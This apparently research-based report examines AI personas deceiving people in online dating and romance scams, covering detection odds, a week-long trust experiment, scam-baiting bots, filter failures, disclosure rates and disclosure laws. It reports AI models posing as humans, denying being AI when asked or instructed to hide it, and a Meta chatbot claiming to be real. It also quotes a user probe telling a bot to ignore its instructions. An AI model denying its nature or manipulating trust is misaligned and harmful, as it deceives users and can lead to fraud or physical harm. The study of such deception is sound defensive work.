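Suppose that a dater is writing to 20 people, one of whom is an AI, and that he judges them as well as the participants in the experiment by Yan and colleagues. He has a 0.317 chance of suspecting the AI. He also has a 0.276 chance of suspecting each of the 19 humans, so on average he suspects about five of them. The probability that any one suspicion is right is

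0.317 / (0.317 + 19 × 0.276) ≈ 0.057

or about 6%. Before he read a word, the chance that a given correspondent was the AI was already 5%, so his suspicion is worth almost nothing. For every AI he caught, he would suspect 16 or 17 real people.

A much better judge, who suspects 80% of AIs and only 10% of humans, would be right about 30% of the time when he suspected an AI (0.8 / (0.8 + 1.9)). To be right even half the time, he would have to suspect no more than about 4% of the humans. That standard is hard to meet even among acquaintances. In *IMPersona* (Shi, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), people chatted for three minutes with either someone they knew or an AI imitating that person. They mistook the real person for an AI about 30% of the time.

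If the better judge accused everyone he suspected, he would insult more than two real people for every AI he exposed, and some of those people would presumably stop writing to him. But saying nothing can do far more harm if a fraudster is running the AI. With a suspicion this unreliable, it is better to make a check that an honest person would never notice, as Epstein did with the weather, than to make an accusation.

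Human daters also use chatbots, so a machine-written message may still come from a person. Scientific American's *So You Fell for a Robot* cites a survey in which 26% of US singles said they used AI to help with dating. Suppose all of them let it write their messages, which is surely an overestimate. In a group of 19 humans and one AI, a perfect detector of machine-written text would then flag the AI and about five of the humans.

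### Does a longer relationship help?

In principle, people should be able to detect a machine given enough time. An AI is eight times as likely as a human to show a sign that the better judge finds suspicious (80% against 10%). One such sign raises the probability that the other side is an AI from 5% to about 30%, and a second, independent one raises it to 77%. Even the weak impressions in the experiment by Yan and colleagues would raise it from 5% to about 50% after some 22 independent repetitions, and a couple who write every evening exchange far more messages than that.

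Impressions of the same correspondent are not independent. If a correspondent works night shifts, that explains every reply they send at four in the morning, so the hundredth such reply adds no evidence beyond the first.

The experiments suggest that extra contact helps people who are already looking for a machine and have something to compare the messages with. In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school students played a chat game in which AIs impersonated them and their classmates. The students improved with repeated play, even though the AIs became more personalised, because they relied less on wording and more on what they knew about each other. They knew that impostors were present and saw which players were AIs after each game. In the study by Shi and colleagues, people who often texted the person being imitated were better at detecting the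 AI, whereas close friends and siblings who seldom texted each other still struggled. The man writing to Dana has never known a human Dana, so his only standard for how she writes is the AI's own messages.

More messages alone do not seem to help people much in spotting a machine. Jones and Bergen found no link between the number of messages and accuracy in the 15-minute chats, and Hager and colleagues found no steady improvement with longer transcripts. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), readers of online discussions did better as threads grew longer, but their accuracy fell close to chance once a thread reached 16 posts, perhaps because their attention faded.

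For someone who isn't looking, a longer relationship may well make detection harder. That person has more evidence, but also a settled idea of who the other side is and more to lose if that idea is wrong. One woman in Whitty's interviews accepted a Nigerian ambassador as the explanation for her general's odd flight. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a seven-day texting experiment in which participants' doubts were brief. Once the researchers revealed that one of each participant's two partners was an AI, 20 of 22 people correctly said which. Like Epstein, they seem to have had the clues before they thought of a machine as the explanation.

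None of these experiments lasted longer than a week. The only evidence on relationships of several months comes from cases such as Epstein's, reported by people who eventually found out.

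## Can an AI posing as a person win trust over days of texting?

Passing as human gives an AI the chance to win someone's trust, but it takes more to get that person to care about it, keep writing for days, and then do what it asks. The most direct evidence comes from *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, which researchers from India, Italy, Australia and Israel published at the USENIX Security conference in August 2026. They interviewed people who had worked in romance-baiting operations, had an AI and a human text the same volunteers for a week, and tested whether content filters detect this kind of conversation.

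### What the fraud workers described

Between 2022 and 2025, the researchers interviewed 145 insiders from fraud compounds in Southeast Asia and five fraud victims. Of the insiders, 115 had done low-level work, most of them as victims of human trafficking. The other 30 included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and took written notes because recording was too dangerous.

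The researchers used insiders' accounts and staffing data to map one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, and found that 87% of its staff contacted strangers and built their trust. The other 13% handled the investment fraud, management, money laundering and technology. The paper's abstract applies the 87% to "scam labor" in general, although it comes from a single division. Splitting the work between workers does seem common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described a systematic hand-off from one worker to another. Senior staff take over once the victim trusts the persona, because a mistake at that point could waste weeks of work.

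From late 2024 the researchers also asked insiders about AI, and all 34 interviewed after that said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish their wording, translate, and draft replies from the conversation so far. "It is all ChatGPT now, I do not speak a single word English," one said. Fewer than 35% described trials in which AI wrote the opening messages or helped one worker keep several chats going at once. Nobody reported an AI that handled the whole trust-building stage by itself.

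In such an operation, a worker decides whom to answer, and a language model writes much of what the victim reads. It would therefore not be quite accurate to call Dana either an AI or a human.

Later reporting describes the same mixture on a larger scale. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a trafficking victim in a Myanmar compound who posed as Ella, a 28-year-old Singaporean woman. He said he chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift, using software that relied on American companies' AI models, and had four days to make each of them fall in love. *Deceptive by Design* (2026), by C4ADS, a US nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude inside software designed for scam operations. C4ADS worked closely with the Associated Press, so the two accounts are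 not independent.

Insiders said cost was the main reason AI had not replaced the workers. Trafficked labour was cheaper than paying for a model, and some compounds also collect a ransom when they let a worker go; one insider's family paid $40,000. This cost advantage may not last. In *Cheap Date?* (December 2026), Francis, Bright and Gallacher priced a romance scam in a simulated online environment. Very small models could not run the scam by themselves, and the safety features of the leading commercial models held up. But mid-sized models with freely available weights could run it for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. Because the simulation had no real victims, it is better evidence of what the conversation would cost than of how much money the scam would bring in.

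KSL's *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps* (September 2026) reports that Anthropic found fake dating apps on which more than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people. Those totals do not establish that anyone stayed for weeks or came to trust a persona.

### A week with two correspondents

The researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, and ten of the remaining 32 withdrew. That left 14 women and eight men from 12 countries, most with a university degree.

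The researchers told participants the study was about how people form relationships online, and asked them each to text two contacts on WhatsApp for seven days, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One contact was a university staff member. The other was an AI posing as a person, which ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Both followed a seven-day plan based on fraud playbooks, kept the conversation platonic, and on the last day asked the participant to install a harmless app.

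Afterwards the participants rated each partner on a five-point scale, and the AI came out ahead on every measure. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if participants in general trusted the two partners equally. Here d is the average gap between a participant's two ratings, in standard deviations of that gap. (*Love, Lies, and Language Models* labels these figures r, but they match d.)

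| Scale | What it asks about | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Whether the participant could confide in the partner | 0.004 | 0.70 |
| Connection | Whether the chats brought closeness and eased loneliness | 0.020 | 0.54 |
| Reliableness | Whether the partner would keep promises | 0.076 | 0.40 |
| Online trust | Whether sharing personal details felt comfortable | 0.085 | 0.39 |
| Overall | The average of the scales | 0.007 | 0.64 |

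The AI did best on the scales about feelings, and its results were less clear on those about dependability. One of the reliableness items was about whether the partner would turn up for a planned meeting, which an AI cannot do.

*AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans*, a WIRED article (Greenberg, 2026), reports average trust scores of 3.78 for the AI and 3.31 for the human. With an effect size of 0.64, the 0.47-point gap has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.14 to 0.80, so the AI's true advantage could be slight or considerable. If participants' individual gaps followed a bell curve, about three in four trusted the AI more than the human.

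When asked to install an app, 46% of the participants installed the one the AI recommended and 18% installed the one the human recommended. The paper reports that 70% to 80% of all the messages they sent went to the AI. It describes this as nearly twice as many as the human received, but those percentages imply between 2.3 and four times as many. One participant called the AI "a very good listener", and another called its company "almost addictive".

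### Better than a human, or about as good?

The paper calls the difference in compliance significant but reports no test of it. The percentages correspond to 10 and 4 of the 22 participants, which is enough for a rough check. Everyone had both partners, so McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no answers, applies. It counts only the people who installed exactly one app, because those who installed both or neither provide no evidence about which partner was more persuasive. If the partners were equally persuasive, each person counted would be equally likely to have installed either app. The result depends on how many participants installed both apps, which the paper does not report.

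| Installed both | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Exact p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

The difference in installations is significant at the usual 0.05 level only if everyone who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If the two decisions were unrelated, about two people would have installed both (10 × 4 / 22 ≈ 1.8). The real number was probably at least that, because some people are more willing than others to install apps. The compliance result is therefore suggestive, but clearly weaker than the trust result.

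The two requests also differed. The human recommended a puzzle game, while the AI asked participants to try a productivity app that it said it had helped to improve. Trying an app that a friend has worked on is a favour, unlike playing a game that a friend likes. The AI had also been mentioning its project since the fifth day, and the paper describes no similar build-up for the game. The researchers reasonably worried that identical requests would arouse suspicion, but swapping the apps for half of the participants would have separated the effect of the partner from that of the request.

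Greenberg reports that the researchers called their human partner an expert in romance scams, but the paper describes the human texters as university staff with six hours of training who texted as part of their regular duties. It does not say how many there were. If there were only a few, the experiment compared an AI with the texting habits of a few particular people.

The researchers expect real fraudsters, who have months of practice and face the threat of punishment, to do better than their staff did. Fraudsters may be more skilled, but this prediction leaves out how much attention they can give each target. A worker who handles 100 conversations in a twelve-hour shift has about seven minutes for each person, and much of what participants praised in the AI was its attention. The experiment cannot separate the effect of what the AI wrote from the effects of how much it wrote and how reliably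 it replied. That distinction would not matter to a fraudster, since an AI can give every target the same attention.

Ten of the people who enrolled, almost a third, withdrew and are missing from the results. The researchers attribute the withdrawals to lack of time or interest and report no harm. But people often stop answering fraudsters because they lose interest, so the analysis may leave out some people a real scam would have lost. Counting all ten as refusals lowers compliance to 31% for the AI and 13% for the human. It doesn't change the McNemar figures, because the test excludes people who refused both requests. The study also told participants to keep talking for 15 minutes a day, which a stranger on a dating app can't require.

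Participants also had reason to trust both partners because both introduced themselves as part of the study team, so in effect a university had vouched for them. The app was also free. The researchers say the 46% should not be read as a prediction of how many people would hand over money.

These problems weaken the claim that the AI beat a human more than the claim that it won people's trust, which hardly depends on the comparison with a human. After a week of texting, 22 mostly well-educated adults gave a program an average of 3.78 out of 5 for trust, and ten of them installed software at its request. A fraud operation would not need much more than that, because an AI that is only about as good as a human worker is worth using if it is cheaper.

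*Synthetic Trust Attacks* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted fraud, cites the 46% and 18% as "direct empirical evidence" that AI outperforms human operators in building trust over time. That claim goes beyond the data. No actual fraudster took part in the experiment, and there seems to be no published replication.

### The doubts, and the sentence that settled them

Some participants did briefly wonder about the AI, usually because it seemed to know so much. Nearly all of them decided that it was human, and according to Greenberg only one worked out the truth unaided. One participant grew suspicious because the answers were so kind, and asked whether the man was using AI to write them. He replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. When the AI forgot someone's name or introduced itself a second time, an apology for being forgetful was enough. (The paper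 also found that leading models, when told to pass as human, denied being an AI every time the researchers asked.)

Whitty's interviewees had also accepted poor explanations. It was sensible for a participant to ask, but only the correspondent could answer, and by then the participant liked him.

Yet once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. In Greenberg's article, Gilad Gressel, the paper's first author, compares them to fraud victims, who find the deception obvious once they know about it. The paper attributes the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that one knew something all along.

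Hindsight bias seems to be an incomplete explanation. It could make participants overrate how suspicious they had been, but it could not have helped them identify the AI, because they had to answer before they learned which partner it was. Guessing would have produced about 11 correct answers. Telling them in one sentence that exactly one of their two partners was an AI, without saying which, was enough to make them use the clues they already had. It helped that they knew this and had a human partner to compare with. A man who writes only to Dana has neither advantage, and a general warning that some profiles are AI would leave him far less certain.

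People who identified the AI did not always take the news calmly. "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real," wrote the participant who had asked about the kind answers. Gressel told Greenberg that some people were "just blown away", and the article describes shock and even denial. The questionnaire also asked whether knowing the truth would have changed how participants responded during the week. Unfortunately, the paper gives no figures for the answers, which would have been the study's closest measure of the effect disclosure might have had.

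### Longer deceptions, with the roles reversed

A week is short for this kind of fraud. The best data on longer exchanges come from a project in which the AI played the victim. In *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) describe Chatterbox, a system they built at the University of California San Diego to collect evidence on how fraudsters work. They created 37 invented people with social media accounts and waited for strangers to make contact. In seven weeks, 4,725 suspected scam accounts contacted them, and Chatterbox held conversations with 568 of these.

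Conversations that reached at least ten turns averaged 44 messages over 7.8 days, and the longest ran to 487 messages over 46 days. SC Media reported on a similar project in August 2026. Ariana Mirian, co-founder of BeeSafe AI, told a security conference that her team had tracked more than 1,000 conversations with scammers, which lasted seven or eight days on average.

In most conversations, the scammers tested in some way whether the victim was genuine. Some simply asked, "are you a real person?", and in 20% of conversations they asked for a selfie. Scammers sometimes asked the first models the team tried whether they were AI, but later models wrote more naturally. References to cryptocurrency addresses or payment accounts typically came after about 70 messages, so many of the longer conversations continued well past the point where a suspicious scammer could have left without losing anything.

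Chatterbox shows that an AI can keep up a false identity for several weeks with someone who has professional reasons to be suspicious. It is weaker evidence about trust, because nobody asked the scammers what they believed. A scammer with dozens of targets may keep answering one they doubt. The scammers also wanted the victim to be real, because a real victim has money. The AI also had human supervision: a member of the research team approved the early messages to each account, checked in after every ten further messages from the scammer, and had to agree to any selfie or change of app.

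In one conversation, the scammer sent a sentence in Chinese about liking sincere communication, followed by a request to improve it. He had apparently meant to paste this into an AI system. Two language models may have been writing to each other for part of that exchange, each on behalf of someone posing as someone else.

Chatterbox's language model cost $72.61 over a month that included the project's busiest period. That excludes the phones and the researchers' time, but it suggests that the price of the model was already a small obstacle in 2025.

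### Why filters find nothing

Software might expose the AI even if neither the target nor a direct question does. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* tested three message-screening tools: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not send real victims' messages to outside services. Instead, they had a language model write 250 romance-baiting dialogues, each covering seven days of contact and trust-building, and three experts checked a sample. They also produced 250 dialogues each of tax scams, online-shopping scams and ordinary chat. A dialogue counted as flagged if the tool flagged any message in it.

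Llama Guard flagged 97.6% of the tax scams and 75.6% of the shopping scams, but only 2% of the romance-baiting dialogues. OpenAI's tool flagged 18.8% of those dialogues and Google's flagged 1.6%. When the researchers read the flagged romance-baiting messages, every one was a false alarm, so none of the three tools had correctly detected any romance baiting. One had classified a fond remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment.

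The failures of the OpenAI and Google tools are not very informative, because those tools look mainly for abusive language and also missed every tax and shopping scam. Llama Guard's results are more informative, since it could recognise fraud when the messages contained threats or talk of payments. A reminder to eat lunch contains neither. A friend and a fraudster are about equally likely to send one, so even a better filter couldn't use it to detect fraud, and blocking such messages would also block those from friends.

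A filter has more evidence if it reads the whole conversation. Each message may be ordinary, but it is unusual for two people to become close very fast and then start discussing investments. *Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (Liu, Lai and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach with a chatbot for the messaging app Line. The chatbot estimates which of seven stages a romance scam has reached and explains its reasoning to the user. Even so, the friendly stage of a scam looks much like the start of a real relationship until the scammer does something a real partner would not. The 250 dialogues stopped before that point, so the test doesn't show whether the three filters would have caught a request for money.

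The stopping point matters because real operations make the hand-off at the same point. The researchers reported their findings to Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in August 2025. When Greenberg asked for comment a year later, OpenAI and Google did not respond. Anthropic replied that the experiment had used an early 2025 model that was no longer available. It said it had since added fraud detection and a romance-scam test that it runs before every launch, and that Claude Opus 5 had responded appropriately in 97% of the test's simulated conversations.

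The researchers answered that the 97% probably refers to complete scams, including the appeal to invest, while their AI only had to keep up a friendly conversation. They had also found that newer models from all three companies would still pass as human in at least some exchanges. Yisroel Mirsky, one of the researchers, expects fraudsters to let an AI build the trust and then have a person make the request. The company whose model wrote the messages would then see weeks of friendly conversation but not the request for money.

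## Do AI systems say what they are when asked?

When a correspondent isn't labeled as human or AI, the person writing to it can still ask what it is. Whether asking helps depends on how people phrase the question and how models answer it. Several recent studies have measured one or both.

### How people ask

*RealityTest* began with a survey of 503 UK adults about times they had doubted whether they were talking to a person or an AI. About nine in ten of these episodes involved customer service, and only three episodes involved dating. To find more of the rare but serious cases, the researchers also read 50 Reddit threads. Of the 356 reports they could sort, 302 concerned customer service and similar uses, and 47 concerned deception such as scams and fake dating profiles.

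They turned these reports into short invented scenes and showed four to each of 784 people in 49 countries. In one scene, "Charlie" from a children's charity texts to ask for a monthly donation, and Charlie's replies are warm and arrive almost instantly. The scene ends as the reader starts to wonder whether Charlie is an AI. Participants then wrote or spoke the message they would send next to find out, which produced 3,152 messages in five languages.

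Only 30.9% of the messages asked directly ("Are you human or an AI chatbot?"). Another 18.0% asked about the correspondent's life ("Are you married?"), 10.7% asked for something an AI might be unable to do, such as a video call, and 3.2% tried to trick the software, for example by telling it to ignore its instructions and give a pancake recipe. The remaining 37.3% did not probe. Some of their writers had misunderstood the task, but many kept chatting, ended the conversation, or checked up on the organisation instead. In the dating scenes, direct questions were less common and requests such as a video call were more common.

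The share who would ask directly in real life is probably lower. The researchers had told these participants that something was odd and given them no task but to investigate it, whereas someone who gets a kind message in real life has no such warning. On the other hand, each participant had only a single message to work with, and someone in real doubt might work up to the question over several evenings.

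### How models answer

The researchers gave each of 17 text models a role, such as a bank's customer service agent, and then asked it the direct questions. They did not tell the models whether to admit to being an AI. A reply counted as disclosure only if the model clearly identified itself as an AI.

Among the 17 text models, the share of replies that disclosed being an AI ranged from 8% for Mistral Large to 92% for Claude Haiku 4.5, with a median of about 30%. Across these and six speech models, 35% of replies claimed to be human and 20% were evasive. OpenAI's GPT-4o disclosed 13% of the time and its later GPT-5.1 86%, so developers can apparently change this behaviour substantially. But bigger or newer models don't always disclose more often. Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed 66% of the time, well below the smaller and older Haiku 4.5.

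The wording of the question accounted for 26% of the variation in disclosure among text models, compared with 18% for the choice of model. Even Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI only about 40% of the time in response to the least effective wordings. Part of the effect of wording may come from the researchers counting remarks like "Definitely a bot" and "Can I speak to a real person please?" as direct questions. A model could reasonably respond to the second by offering to fetch a colleague, whereas "Are you an AI?" presumably leaves less room for a reasonable answer that doesn't disclose.

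Disclosure also varied with the setting. Models disclosed that they were AI in 61% of replies when they played companions or similar roles, where the user already knows. When they played someone on a dating app, where the user doesn't know and has more need of an honest answer, they disclosed in 17%, the lowest rate for any text setting. Nobody had told them to hide that they were AI in either case. A likely explanation is that a model continues its role in the most plausible way, and nearly everyone who chats on a dating site in its training text is a person.

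Operators can also suppress disclosure deliberately. The researchers gave the three best text models and the three best speech models a one-sentence instruction to conceal that they were AIs, and disclosure fell to between 3% and 27%. Opus 4.6, which had disclosed nearly 90% of the time when given no role, dropped below 5%.

### How many people would find out

Multiplying the share of people who ask directly by the share of honest answers gives a rough estimate of how many doubtful people would learn the truth. With the most forthcoming model, it is

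0.31 × 0.92 ≈ 0.285

or just over 28%. With the middle model it is about 9%. If the operator has told the model to hide, even the best result in the suppression test gives only 0.31 × 0.27, or about 8%. For dating, the average rate of 17% gives about 5%, and the true figure would be lower because fewer people ask directly there.

These calculations assume that each person makes one attempt and that a model never discloses in response to an indirect question. The second assumption slightly understates how often some models disclose. When participants' messages for the social media scenes asked only about the correspondent's life, Haiku 4.5 still disclosed 61% of the time, while Mistral Large, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did.

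Asking several times should help, but perhaps less than independent attempts would, because models answer fairly consistently. If each attempt had an independent 17% chance of success, five attempts would raise the chance to 61%. But when the researchers asked Haiku 4.5 the same question in the same scene five times, in separate conversations, it gave the same kind of answer all five times in 84% of cases. Within one conversation, an earlier denial also stays in the text, and a model that continues the text plausibly will tend to repeat it. A suspicious user therefore has more to gain from rewording the question than from repeating it.

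The estimate also leaves out everyone who never becomes suspicious. If one in five unaware users ever doubted the correspondent enough to investigate, the 28% would shrink to about 6% of all unaware users. The one-in-five figure is hypothetical, since no study has measured that share in relationships that last for months.

### Asking later in the conversation

Someone who has written to Dana, an AI persona, for five weeks might ask whether Dana is an AI. The length of the conversation could make the model less likely to say yes, because another human-sounding reply is the natural continuation of hundreds of messages about night shifts and a divorce. But it could also have the opposite effect, since the operator's original instructions are now a smaller part of the text and the model's training towards honesty might have more influence.

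*RealityTest*, which has the most relevant results so far, asked the six best models about their identity after 0, 5, 10 or 20 turns of conversation and found that length had no consistent effect. After 20 turns, the same model could disclose much more often in one scene, much less often in another, and equally often in a third. OpenAI's GPT-Audio models, which take spoken questions, disclosed less often as conversations grew longer, but the change generally couldn't be predicted from the model alone.

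Some of this unpredictability could come from how the researchers built the conversations. A language model wrote both sides of one conversation for each scene and length, and the researchers reused it for every model they tested. A large change in one scene may therefore reflect a quirk of a single script. The tested models were also continuing lines that another simulation had written for them, whereas a model playing Dana would have to contradict its own earlier claims.

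Twenty turns is also about one evening of texting. In a relationship that lasts months, the conversation may become longer than the model can process at once, and the app may keep only a summary of older messages. If that summary includes "Dana is a nurse who grew up in Leeds", every new conversation starts with the false biography. No published test covers this situation.

For a user in doubt, a denial is weak evidence that the correspondent is human, because a model with the wrong instructions will deny being an AI early or late in the relationship. An admission is much stronger evidence, since a human would rarely claim to be a machine except as a joke. One honest answer can end the deception, so it may be worth asking again weeks after a denial.

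### Why other tests found anything from 0% to 99.9%

Three other tests produced very different figures, mainly because the researchers asked different questions and gave the models different instructions.

| Test | Question | Instructions to the model | Replies that disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diep | How it acquired its expertise, and similar | None, or a plain AI assistant | 99.8–99.9% |
| Diep | The same | A professional role | 36.2% |
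| Gausen and colleagues | Direct | A plain assistant | Close to 100% for most models |
| Gausen and colleagues | Direct | A simple persona | Under 50% for most models |
| Gausen and colleagues | Direct | A persona and an order to hide | Under 1.5% |
| *RealityTest* | Direct, in people's own words | A role in a realistic scene | 8–92%, depending on the model |
| *RealityTest* | The same | A role and an order to hide | 3–27%, best models only |
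| *Love, Lies, and Language Models* | Direct | A human persona and an order to hide | 0% |

The near-perfect scores show that models can readily describe themselves as AIs. In Diep's audit, they did so even when asked only where their knowledge came from, because the obvious answer was to describe their training. Assigning them a professional role gave them another obvious answer, and disclosure fell to an average of 36.2% across four roles. The rate was 60.1% for a financial advisor and 24.0% for a neurosurgeon. The profession itself may not explain this gap, because Diep used only one wording for each role and described the neurosurgeon in grander terms.

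He also found that telling the model it was "roleplaying as" a neurosurgeon lowered disclosure from 22.7% to 12.4%, though operators might expect a reminder that it is playing a role to keep it honest. Model size explained almost none of the differences in disclosure between models.

Gausen and colleagues asked six text models 20 versions of the direct question. Giving the models a persona with only a name, a sex and an age lowered the disclosure rate of most of them from almost 100% to under 50%, and longer descriptions could lower it further. An operator could cause this unintentionally by giving a chatbot a pleasant character.

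The 0% comes from the same research team that ran the seven-day texting experiment. They gave the persona instructions from that experiment to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7, then asked each model five questions 20 times. Some questions added moral pressure, such as a statement that the person was not comfortable talking to an AI in disguise. None of the 300 replies disclosed that the model was an AI. If the replies were independent, the true rate for those models and questions is very likely below about 1%. That figure doesn't apply to every model, because the best ones in *RealityTest* sometimes disclosed despite an order to hide. But in all three studies that gave such an order, the models usually obeyed it.

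### Big sis Billie

A chatbot can contradict a label that identifies it as AI. In August 2025 Reuters reported the death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old man from New Jersey who had been cognitively impaired since a stroke. He had been exchanging romantic messages on Facebook Messenger with "Big sis Billie", an AI character created by Meta. The chat carried a notice that AI generated the messages, but Billie's first few texts pushed it off the screen.

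Billie, a Meta chatbot, repeatedly told a man that it was real, invited him to an apartment in New York and gave him an address. In March 2025 he set out to meet Billie, fell in the dark while hurrying to catch a train, and died of his injuries after three days on life support. Meta declined to tell Reuters why it let its chatbots claim to be real people.

Meta had labelled the chat, so Wongbandue was nominally an aware user, but he seems to have believed what Billie told him. That is understandable even apart from his impairment, because the notice was a general statement in small print, while the assurance came from someone he liked and answered his particular doubt. One case cannot show how often this happens, but this is a clear example of a failure that a truthful answer could have prevented. Meta ran the app and had created both the character and the underlying AI, so it controlled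 everything needed to provide that answer.

### A rule for models that play a role

Gausen and colleagues propose a rule that lets a model play a role but requires it to answer truthfully when someone asks whether it is an AI. The rule forbids evasive replies as well as denials. They want developers to build it into the model, or into a filter coupled so closely to the model that operators cannot easily remove it.

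The main objection to requiring chatbots to say they are AI whenever they are asked is that it would spoil role-play. Suppose a user is writing a detective story with a chatbot, and the detective asks a suspect, "Are you even human?" The question is part of the story, so a statement about language models would be the wrong answer. One could limit the rule to sincere questions, but the model would then have to judge sincerity from text alone, and a sincere question can look like banter. After five weeks of texting a chatbot called Dana, a worried man might well ask, "You're not a robot, are you? haha"

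A model that falsely denies being an AI can do much more harm than one that discloses it unnecessarily. A false denial can leave someone sending money to a person who does not exist, while an unnecessary disclosure interrupts a story for one line, and the user can tell the model to go on. It therefore makes sense for models to disclose in doubtful cases, and to stay in character only where the user, rather than the operator, has clearly set up the fiction. An operator's claim that everything is role-play should carry little weight, since a fraudster would make the same claim.

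Another objection concerns privacy. The rule would let a business keep its supplier secret, but a person who relies on AI to write, perhaps because of a disability, may not want every correspondent to know. The rule does not apply to that case, at least as long as a human reads the messages and decides what to send.

A rule about the model's own identity doesn't cover messages it drafts for a person to send. Fraud workers who use ChatGPT to write their messages can paste in a victim's "Are you real?" and ask for a charming reply. The model is then helping a human answer a question about that human, so "Of course I'm real" is true in a sense, even though the victim is reading affectionate messages written by a machine in the name of an invented person.

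Gausen and colleagues also describe ways to train models to disclose that they are AI. Developers already reward models for replies that people or other models rate highly, and they could include honesty about identity in the ratings, though the model might learn to say "As an AI" at every turn. Developers could also write disclosure as a principle and have the model criticise its own replies against it. This makes the policy easy to read and change but may miss unusual cases. Or they could train the model on instructions that tell it to hide that it is an AI, so that it learns that instructions can change its tone but not whether it discloses.

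A filter would work alongside the model, recognising questions about identity and either inserting an honest answer or blocking an evasive one. Developers can update a filter quickly, but attackers may find ways around it. The filter would also have to recognise the many ways real people phrase such questions, and the questions collected for *RealityTest* could help.

The researchers did not test any of these methods. They did try adding a standing instruction to disclose when asked, but disclosure stayed below 25% when a competing instruction told the model to hide that it was an AI. Adding instructions therefore seems a poor substitute for training. However, anyone who downloads a model's weights can train the behaviour out again. Gausen and colleagues call disclosure the only mechanism that operators cannot remove on their own. That seems too strong for models with downloadable weights,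 though it is closer to the truth for models that operators can reach only through the developer's servers.

### What the developers promise

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, comes close to the proposed rule. Under the version published in January 2026, Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who asks directly and sincerely. Operators may give it another name and personality, and role-play the user has set up does not count as lying.

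The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* gave operators more freedom by letting them override the rule against lying. It encouraged outside developers to follow OpenAI's principles on transparency about its models' behaviour but did not require them to, and noted that users can always get a transparent experience in OpenAI's own products. That option is little help to someone who talks to the model under another name in another company's app and doesn't know that OpenAI is involved.

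These documents state aims that the models do not always meet. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call OpenAI's rulebook a "north star" and say the company is still bringing its systems into closer alignment with it.

The same gap appears at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6, released shortly after the constitution, disclosed that it was an AI less than 5% of the time in *RealityTest* when instructed to hide it. The published figures for that condition do not separate evasions from denials, so some of the replies may have technically followed Anthropic's rule.

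## What do disclosure laws require as a relationship goes on?

Developers can change their own disclosure rules, and their models often don't follow them, so several governments now require disclosure by law. Most of the laws on AI companions date from 2025 or 2026. They generally require a notice at the start of an exchange, and many also require a reminder after some hours.

### From bots that sell to bots that befriend

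California's first bot law, which took effect in July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An operator who discloses the bot is not liable. In a later analysis, the California Legislature describes a bot as an automated account "designed to mimic or behave like the account of a person", which fits an AI persona like Dana. But the law doesn't apply if Dana only offers company, and money sent to a supposed girlfriend in trouble probably doesn't count as a purchase.

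New York's law on AI companions took effect on November 5, 2025 (New York State Legislature, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1700*). Its definition of a companion lists memory of past sessions, unprompted emotional questions and continuing personal dialogue, joined by "and", so a system apparently needs all three to qualify. An app that remembers everything and discusses a user's divorce every night might fall outside the law if it asks how he feels only when he raises the subject.

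Under New York State Senate's *Notifications* (2025), the opening notice "need not exceed once per day", though an operator may show it more often. There is no daily limit on how often the three-hour reminder is required.

California's SB 243, *Companion chatbots* (California Legislature, 2025), requires an operator to notify an adult only if the chatbot would mislead a reasonable person into thinking it was human, and it sets no schedule for repeating the notice. It requires reminders every three hours only for users the operator knows are minors. The governor signed the act on October 13, 2025. Because it names no general starting date, it took effect on January 1, 2026, under California's usual rule. Operators must begin annual reports to the state's suicide prevention office on July 1, 2027.

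Twelve states had passed companion bot laws by September 2026, according to *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The laws in New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027. All twelve require disclosure. Most apply to humanlike bots that sustain a relationship, but those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that simulates human conversation, which avoids disputes over what makes a chatbot a companion.

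Washington State Legislature's *Regulating artificial intelligence companion chatbots* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a companion from claiming to be human to any user, "including when asked". They must also prevent any output that conflicts with the notice. Meta's Big sis Billie would have been a clear case for this rule. The law contains no exception for role-play, so read strictly, it might forbid Dana from describing a childhood in Leeds to a man who chose her from a menu and wants to hear about it.

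### Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to tell people that they are talking to an AI. It covers nearly every AI system that converses directly with people, whether or not the system offers companionship. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use under its own name. The duty has applied since August 2, 2026. A recent amendment delayed some other parts of the act, including the rule on machine-readable marks for systems already on the market, but not this duty.

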